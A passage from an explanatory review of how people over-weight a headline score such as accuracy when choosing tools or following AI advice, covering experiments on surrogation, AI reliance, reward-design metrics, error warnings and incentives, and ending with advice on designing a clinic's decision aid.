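An experiment made up entirely of conflict choices like the one in the first row could not produce this ratio. A 60% share for A shows only that *w*<sub>S</sub> is 0.4 larger than *w*<sub>F</sub>, which would also be true of weights of 2.0 and 1.6. Choices like those in the bottom row, where score and fit agree, give the sum of the two weights. The 88% there has log-odds of 2.0, and weights that add up to 2.0 and differ by 0.4 must be 1.2 and 0.8. The experiment also needs choices like those in the third row, where the tool with the higher score is the better choice. Without them, someone who always picked the less accurate tool could appear to be an excellent judge of fit.

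Estimating each person's weights separately is worthwhile. If half the participants looked only at accuracy and the other half only at missed patients, the average would look like a sensible compromise that nobody had made. The second explanation, that the measure takes the place of the goal, predicts that some people will have a *w*<sub>F</sub> close to zero. For them the ratio becomes very large and unstable, so the score's share of the total weight is a better figure to report. In the example, this share is 60% but should be 38%.

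Individual estimates require many choices from each person. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged 160 photographs, giving the probability that the person shown was over 21, and the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to an AI's recommendations. Participants who believed the AI was 30 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.1 more weight on average, out of a total of 1. Believing in the AI may have caused people to rely on it, but people who already relied on it may also have come to rate it more highly. To learn how people respond to a score's reliability, an experimenter should therefore vary the reliability directly.

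### Why watching people is not enough

If the 1.5 had come from a record of real purchases instead of an experiment, we could not tell whether the buyers were biased. They might be giving accuracy 2.4 times the weight it deserves, or they might be choosing without bias for clinics where accuracy is worth that much more, perhaps because false alarms do more harm there.

*From Observation to Intervention* proves a result of this kind. In its model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds at some unknown rate, and learns from the results. An observer sees which options the user picks but not how they turn out. The user may have a fixed bias in perception, so that they register a success as a success with probability *u* and a failure as a success with probability *v*. An option with a true success rate of *μ* then seems to succeed at the rate

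*ν* = *uμ* + *v*(1 − *μ*).

If *u* is 0.75 and *v* is 0.15, options that really succeed 60% and 20% of the time will seem to the biased user to succeed 51% and 27% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 51% and 27% of the time has the same experiences. If both users start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, every possible sequence of choices is equally likely from either of them. No method can therefore be right more than half the time about both users, however much data it has. In simulations, standard classifiers were right about 50% of the time even after 800 choices.

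An observer who intervenes can separate explanations that fit the user's behaviour equally well, but the proof of this concerns *confirmation bias*, not performance bias. The more a user with confirmation bias believes in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. If the observer repeatedly makes a favourite option fail, an unbiased user will drop it, while a biased user will misread the failures and keep choosing it. If the user was confident in the option to begin with, a finite number of forced failures is enough to tell the two users apart at any error rate the observer will accept. In one simulated case, 260 rounds were guaranteed to be enough, and 16 were enough to tell the users apart fairly reliably.

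Forcing failures doesn't work for some fixed biases. If *v* is zero, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so forced failures look the same to biased and unbiased users, and an observer still can't tell them apart. An intervention helps only if the two would respond to it differently. Nobody has yet shown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching, and the paper's tests used simulated users and language models, not people. According to the paper, researchers should never fabricate outcomes for real users, and 16 failures in a row would drive many of them away.

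Unlike this observer, the experimenter in the clinic experiment knows what accuracy is worth, because the experimenter sets the pay. Suppose the experimenter tells participants that only half of any lead in accuracy carries over from the test to the clinic. This halves *b*, so the warranted ratio falls from 0.625 to about 0.31. People who inflate every score by a factor of 2.4 would also halve their ratio, from 1.5 to 0.75, but so would unbiased people who had wrongly assumed that accuracy was worth 2.4 times as much. Only the comprehension check, in which participants calculate what a tool would pay, can separate an inflated weight from a misunderstanding.

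### Which change tests which explanation

The experimenter can test each of the four explanations with a different change:

| What the experimenter changes | Explanation tested | Result expected if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shows accuracy as a bar and missed patients as a number, or the reverse | Numbers are easier to compare | *w*<sub>S</sub>/*w*<sub>F</sub> is lower when accuracy is the bar |
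| Removes the accuracy rates after many choices, then asks what the clinic wants to achieve | The measure takes the place of the goal | People still choose the tool with the fewest mistakes of any kind, and some say the aim is accuracy |
| Ends a bonus for accuracy and the need to justify choices | The score is rewarded and easy to defend | The ratio falls to about 0.625 |
| Halves the share of an accuracy lead that carries over to the clinic | The score is usually good evidence | The ratio halves, from 1.5 to 0.75 in the example |

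The first row uses Chang and colleagues' format swap. Both attributes are numbers in the basic experiment, so a difference in format cannot explain any bias there.

Another test is to remove the accuracy rates and show how many patients each tool missed and how many false alarms it gave. Someone who has come to want accuracy will still treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accuracy attracted people only because it was an easy number, its influence should disappear once the rates are removed. A group that never saw accuracy rates provides the comparison. This test doesn't need a bonus, since managers in *Surrogation* substituted the measure for the goal when no pay depended on it.

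The question about the clinic's aim is a weaker test, because people can remember a goal perfectly and still use accuracy to judge which option meets it. Testing whether people remember the figures is a separate check, which Chang and colleagues ran in their hotel study. People recalled 93.3% of the values they had seen as numbers and 91.7% of those they had not seen as numbers. Differences in recall did not explain their choices.

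Suppose participants in the third row get an extra 40 cents for each unit of score. A unit is now worth 90 cents to them, the ratio that maximises their earnings rises to 1.125, and tool A earns them 10 cents more than B. Choosing A harms the imaginary clinic but is not a mistake for them. If the ratio implied by their choices returns to 0.625 after the bonus ends, they were choosing A for the money. If it stays high, the bonus may have changed what they believe or want, which would support the second explanation.

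Even a drop doesn't fully settle the question, because Choi and colleagues found that pay also affects how readily people substitute a measure for a goal. The experimenter should also vary the reward and the need to justify separately. Some participants should be told that the people judging their choices will see only the accuracy rates, and others that these judges will see everything.

In the last row, people who treat the score as evidence should cut their ratio in half. If the ratio barely changes, they are following the score out of habit or for some other reason. Giving them more choices and showing the result after each one would help separate these two possibilities, because a habit based on past experience should weaken as new experience contradicts it. The analysis then has to allow for learning, since the weights will change during the experiment.

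More than one explanation may be right, so it is better to combine the four changes in one study than to run four separate studies. Combining two formats, two reward schemes and two levels of reliability makes eight groups, and the experimenter can remove the accuracy rates for everybody at the end. The combined study would also show whether one change affects another, such as whether the format matters less when people can earn a bonus.

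Some rival explanations need separate tests. The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* list eight possible causes besides ease of comparison and the experiments relevant to each. To test one of these, carelessness, Chang and colleagues made people wait ten seconds while they considered two public projects. The format still affected their choices.

### Ratings, explanations and small stakes

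Asking people how far they trust each tool would be much easier, but their answers can be misleading. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and supported it with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Sixty-five people used both versions.

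Most participants trusted the version with ingredient lists more (65%) and preferred it overall (63%). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with photographs. When people saw which pictures the AI had classed as similar, they could tell that it had mistaken churros for sweet potato fries.

Their preference for the ingredient lists may have been justified. When the AI was right, people did slightly better with the lists (81% versus 78%), though that difference could be chance. If the difference is real, the lists help more whenever the AI is right more than five times out of six. We can't tell from the ratings alone which kind of help is better because, as with the clinic's tools, that depends on which errors occur and how often.

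The preference changed when another group had to predict what the AI would decide instead of judging the meals themselves, with 62% preferring the version with photographs. Asking participants to predict what a tool will do therefore can't replace having them choose one and experience the result.

Asking people to explain themselves may also change what they do. When 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, like the group that had predicted the AI's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, are too few to be sure, but this possibility is a good reason to wait until participants have finished choosing before asking them to explain their choices.

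Measures of behaviour can also mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted decisions, notes that researchers often record how frequently people agree with an AI or switch to its answer. Neither figure measures whether they were right to do so. The clinic experiment would have the same flaw if it reported only how often people chose the more accurate tool, because that tool is the correct choice in only half the rows of the table of choices.

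Pay is the hardest problem to remove. Paying people for achieving the goal makes their choices easier to judge, but it also means they are deciding about small sums of money as well as patients. Kaur and colleagues found conflicting evidence on how much this matters. In one study, rewards affected how much people over-relied on an AI, while in another, the amount at stake made no difference to their trust in a model. A participant who stands to lose 30 cents may skip the arithmetic and pick the higher accuracy rate. The same person would study the figures closely before buying software for a hospital, though a real buyer may also have to satisfy a board.

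Raising the stakes for some participants would show whether the ratio moves towards 0.625 when they can earn more by being careful. The experimenter could also recruit people who buy medical software, ask them in advance how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient, and use each person's answer to calculate their warranted ratio. These participants would have a real goal, but the experimenter would have to trust that they had stated it correctly.

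## What reduces the bias, and what each remedy shows about its cause

The four explanations predict that different remedies will work, so a remedy's success or failure helps to test them. However, a remedy can work without removing the original cause. The studies below measured outcomes such as how often people chose the better option, followed bad advice or treated a measure as the strategy. They didn't compare the weight people gave a score with the weight it deserved.

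### Making fit easier to see

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent to collect as much reward as it can, so the *reward function*, the rule that sets the rewards, determines what the agent pursues. An engineer often has to choose this rule for an expert who knows the job but not reinforcement learning. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) devised the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, a number that measures how well a reward function matches the expert's preferences.

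To compute it, the expert ranks several examples of behaviour from best to worst. The reward function gives a second ranking, according to how much reward each example would earn on average. Let *P* be the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and *Q* the number they put in opposite orders. *X* counts the pairs that tie only in the reward function's ranking, and *Y* those that tie only in the expert's. Then

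coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)).

It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky style of driving that ends in a safe trip 90% of the time and a crash the other 10% earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs and there are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

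Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that had to find food and water on a small grid and spend as little time hungry as possible. They could always see the expert's ranking of 12 examples and video clips of each. With only this material and the reward functions themselves, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficients, they were right 93% of the time, and a chart comparing the rankings raised this to 95%.

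Eleven people is a very small sample, though everyone tried all three versions and the gap is large. The examples already contained the necessary information, as one participant remarked, but going through them all was slow and hard. The coefficient let participants compare that information at a glance. Its success fits the first explanation, that people use whatever is easiest to compare, but the study didn't test whether they had been drawn to a rival score.

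The test also favoured the coefficient. The researchers derived the "expert's" ranking from how long the agent went without hunger in each example, and they judged the trained agents by the same standard, so participants could do well just by picking the higher coefficient. Real experts make mistakes, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead people when the stated preferences are wrong.

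Another way to show fit is to pick a situation where two options behave very differently. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tried this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a grid game over five rounds. After each round, the agent changed in response to the corrections, and most participants could keep the new version or go back to the old one. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. One group watched both versions on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

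When an update had made the agent worse across all 18 test boards, people who saw the strongest contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, worse than chance. When an update had helped, the two groups did about equally well.

A good result on the familiar board was rather like a misleading score, because it was real evidence about that board but poor evidence about the rest. Expecting an update to help was also reasonable, since 65% of updates improved the agent overall in a control group that received every update automatically. People were much more willing to give up this expectation once they saw clear evidence against it, as the fourth explanation predicts. But the researchers could find the most revealing board only because they already had a rule for scoring the agent on every board, and a designer who doesn't know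 what the user wants can't choose the revealing case.

People were about equally satisfied with the two displays, so asking which one they liked would not have identified the better one. Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence was higher with the explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so if anything they gave its record too little weight.

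Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They prove that an explanation computed from the facts of a case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both. It can help real people only because they don't make full use of that information. A designer should therefore work out how much a perfect reasoner could gain from the available information, how much of that gain people already achieve unaided, and then whether the explanation increases it. If a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, a director who would otherwise buy tool A can gain the equivalent of 210 false alarms from a better display, while one who already prefers B can gain nothing.

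A display also can't help people who would rather not look at it, such as the participants in *Preference for Explainable AI* who avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment.

### Saying how often the AI is wrong

"80% correct" and "20% wrong" mean the same thing, but the second phrase might make people more careful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this wording and a more general warning in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples with one fairly even mix of cells, and right about the rest. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

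The first experiment, with 175 students, compared the two phrases with no information about accuracy. The third, with 243 people, tested a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and included a group that never received AI advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | Information given | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
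|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, but no AI advice at any stage | 4% (AI never on) | 6% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the group with no information only in the second half of the stage with AI advice. This result gives some support for telling people about an AI's errors, but the difference between the two phrases could easily be due to chance.

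The general warning seemed to work in the second experiment, with 198 people, where it cut errors on these samples from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on. It made little difference in the third experiment, where warned people still made about eight times as many errors with the AI's help as people who worked alone. The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off. The warned group then no longer differed reliably from people who had never had advice, but it didn't differ reliably from the unwarned group either.

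In the third experiment, over 80% of the participants who had the AI's help said they had noticed it make mistakes, and both groups' average estimates of its error rate were within four percentage points of the true figure, 16.7%. So misjudging how often the AI was wrong can't be the main reason they followed it. It is reasonable to follow an adviser that is right five times out of six in a close case, unless you are better at close cases yourself. People working alone were better at them than the AI, but those with its help may not have realised that they could be too.

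Describing the tools by their error rates, as in "20% wrong", would also make the clinic's problem worse. Tool A is wrong 4% of the time and tool B 10%, so B would look two and a half times as bad. The director needs to know what kinds of error each tool makes, because A misses 70% of urgent patients and B misses 10%. Vicente and Matute found no reliable difference in how readily people followed an AI that missed sick patients and one that raised false alarms, but they hadn't told participants how much harm each mistake would do. A clinic shouldn't assume that its staff will be more careful about missed patients unless somebody tells them how much a missed patient matters.

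### Paying people to think for themselves

Following an AI can be sensible even for someone who would do better alone, because thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set this out in a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *h* the chance that the person would be right alone, *c* the cost of the effort and *r* the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer. A person who wants to earn as much as possible for their effort follows the AI when

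*p* ≥ *h* − *c*/*r*.

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and thinking about the question is as unpleasant as losing 0.6 pence. Someone who would be right 80% of the time will then follow any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. A bonus of *c*/*h*, or 0.75 pence, for each question they solve correctly themselves would offset the effort of thinking, because they would earn it 80% of the time and so gain 0.6 pence on average.

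Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses with 180 people who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they could accept the AI's answer or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any right answer. A second group earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the picture themselves. A third group earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus 6 more if they had solved the picture themselves when the AI had low confidence.

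| Pay scheme | AI's answer accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | Pictures completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but their effects on accuracy are much less certain. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be far too small to detect with 60 people in each group. People with this bonus also completed fewer pictures. Multiplying the averages suggests that they got about 15 right each, compared with 16 for people with no bonus, so an employer who cares about volume might prefer no bonus.

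Some people also collected the money without thinking. When every picture carried a bonus, they often chose to "solve" a picture and then gave the AI's answer (45%, compared with 17% with no bonus). Some of these matches were honest agreement, but several participants admitted they gave the AI's answer for the money.

The results show that pay can strongly affect how much people rely on an AI. They don't show that people relied on it because of pay, since a large enough bonus can also overcome a habit or a misunderstanding. If a hospital wants its nurses to challenge the software, it should reward them for catching cases the tool is likely to get wrong. Rewarding them for disagreeing, or for claiming to have checked, will produce more disagreement and more claims.

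### Changing who chooses the goal and the measure

Choi and colleagues (2013) found that managers who took part in choosing the strategy were less likely to treat the measure as the strategy, but just deliberating about it had no such effect. Talking about the goal may therefore not be enough to keep a measure from replacing it in people's minds. For example, a meeting at which the director hears about urgent patients may achieve little if somebody else has already decided what the clinic wants. Letting the director help decide how bad a missed case is would be closer to what worked.

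This complicates the second explanation, because if people simply forgot the goal, discussing it should have reminded them of it. Perhaps people hold on to a goal better when they have committed to it, or when choosing it has made them compare it with alternatives. Choi and colleagues call involvement in the choice both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" seems too strong, because other remedies also reduce it.

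One remedy is to let managers change the measures. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang report an experiment on investment in new products. Flexible measurement systems reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up another. The researchers give the example of a carmaker that measures innovation by counting new features. A manager who notices that customers now care more about after-sales service could add a measure of that. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, they explain that inviting managers to ask whether a measure is still suitable reminds them that the measure and the strategy are different.

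The second explanation describes this mistake, so the remedy's success supports that explanation. Flexibility would probably work less well where the third explanation applies, because a manager whose bonus depends on the measure could use that freedom to pick a measure that is easier to raise.

Another remedy lets people explain their decisions in words. In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, Bentley (2019) found that people whose pay depended on an imperfect measure distorted their decisions less, and surrogated less, when they could add an explanation that nobody could verify. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* applies the finding to computer technicians whose employer counts how many requests they close per shift. A technician could explain that they closed fewer requests because they took the time to fix a difficult fault properly.

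A poor score is easier to defend when people can explain it, which suggests that the need to defend scores was part of the problem, as in the third explanation. The chance to explain may also have affected beliefs indirectly. If people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done for a bonus, those who distort their decisions less will have less to rationalise. But writing an explanation could also make people think about the goal, so the result doesn't distinguish the second explanation from the third.

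But asking for reasons can backfire. Hsee's research on lay rationalism suggests that people who look for good reasons tend to favour whatever has hard figures behind it. Bentley's participants already had a figure that counted for or against them, and the narrative let them add what the figure left out. If the director has to "justify the purchase with evidence" on a form, the answer might just be "A has the highest accuracy". Asking the director what the accuracy rate leaves out seems more likely to help.

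### When the number for fit becomes the next score

Several of these remedies replace one number with another, and people can follow the new number as blindly as the old one. *Surrogation* found that a measure alone was enough to cause surrogation, even without a bonus, so a measure of fit could cause it too.

A new ranking of the clinic's tools by the share of urgent patients they find would put B ahead of A, but it would put a tool that flags everybody ahead of both:

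| Tool | Harm, if a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms | Accuracy | Urgent patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 145 | 90% | 90% |
| A | 355 | 96% | 30% |
| Flags nobody | 500 | 95% | 0% |
| Flags everybody | 950 | 5% | 100% |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can compare each ranking with the clinic's own, which runs from the least harm to the most. The accuracy ranking gets four of the six pairs right and two wrong, for a coefficient of 0.33. The new ranking gets three right and three wrong, for a coefficient of 0, so the new measure ranks the whole market less well than accuracy does, even though it corrected the director's mistake.

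The coefficient has the same weakness. It counts the pairs in the wrong order but doesn't weight them by importance. In the driving example, a reward function that ranked risky driving above staying parked had a coefficient of 0.67. Another that ranked staying parked above a safe trip, and got everything else right, would also have 0.67, even though only the first mistake could kill somebody. An engineer who looked only at the coefficient couldn't tell the two functions apart, which may be why most participants in the study by Muslimani and colleagues preferred to have the chart as well.

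The coefficient also depends on whose ranking it uses. If a missed case were only as bad as two false alarms, the four tools would do 105, 75, 100 and 950 units of harm, in the order of the table. Accuracy would then rank them perfectly, giving it a coefficient of 1. A hospital that asked the wrong person how bad a missed case is could therefore get a high coefficient for a score that serves its actual goal poorly.

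Using more than one measure can reduce the bias somewhat, as Choi and colleagues found with managers' pay. In the clinic, showing both missed patients and false alarms would reveal the problem with a tool that flags nobody and with one that flags everybody. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh missed patients against false alarms, and a combined score would hide that decision again.

### Explanations that tell users what they want to hear

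An explanation in the user's own terms can hide a poor fit between the user and an AI's advice, even though it should make the fit easier to judge. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) first had 167 people make decisions on their own and estimated which criteria each person used. They then gave participants AI advice with explanations shifted, to different degrees, from the AI's actual criteria towards the participant's. The advice stayed the same, and participants didn't know the explanations had been changed until afterwards.

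The shifted explanation was a weighted average of the model's weights and the person's. Suppose a triage tool gives heart rate 80% of the weight and pain 20%, while a nurse does the opposite. An explanation shifted three quarters of the way towards the nurse would give heart rate 35% and pain 65%. The nurse would think the tool had relied mainly on pain, when it had relied mainly on heart rate.

People agreed with the AI more often about whether someone earned over $50,000 a year when the shift was at least three quarters, and about whether someone would want a second date when it was at least one quarter. When people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, their agreement with the AI didn't change reliably, but explanations that described it less accurately still increased their trust and satisfaction.

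The study shows that a remedy aimed at fit can create a false impression of fit, though it isn't direct evidence about performance bias because no score was involved. Once the researchers revealed what they had done, 71.8% of participants objected to it in the reoffending task, and 95.2% said that such changes need disclosure. Disclosure would help only if people could also check the explanation against what the AI had actually used, so Yang and colleagues also recommend ways to verify it.

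### Designing a decision aid for the clinic

The designer should start with the goal, before the director sees any accuracy rates. The director and the doctors who will use the tool should decide together how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. They should make this choice themselves, since hearing about a strategy or discussing it may not be enough. Suppose they choose ten false alarms.

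The aid should then show both tools in one table, with missed patients and false alarms as numbers in the same format. It could add the harm from each tool at the clinic's chosen value, 355 for A and 145 for B, with a note that the ranking reverses if a missed case is less bad than three false alarms. This keeps the value judgment visible, so the harm figure is less likely to become another score that nobody questions. The aid can leave out the accuracy rate, since it adds nothing to these figures.

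Showing a few cases where the tools disagree would make the difference easier to understand. B finds at least 30 urgent patients that A misses, but it also raises at least 90 false alarms that A doesn't. The designer should include some of each, because showing only the most dramatic cases, the missed heart attacks, would make B look better than it is. Any explanation of a recommendation should give the tool's actual basis for it, even if the nurses would have preferred a different one.

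None of this will do much good if the board still rewards accuracy, so the board should see the same table as the director and judge the purchase by the same standard. A short written explanation of what the figures leave out would let the director defend a less accurate tool. After the purchase, the clinic should have nurses focus on checking the tool's least certain results, rather than rely on a warning that the software makes mistakes. It should also avoid paying nurses merely for overruling the tool. The clinic should review the value of ten periodically, since losing several doctors could make false alarms much more harmful.

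Finally, the designer should test whether the aid improves choices, rather than rely on buyers' opinions of it. Half of a group of buyers, chosen at random, could use the aid while the other half use the sellers' brochures. As in the clinic experiment, the more accurate tool should be the right choice in some of the test cases, such as a clinic where a missed case is only as bad as two false alarms.
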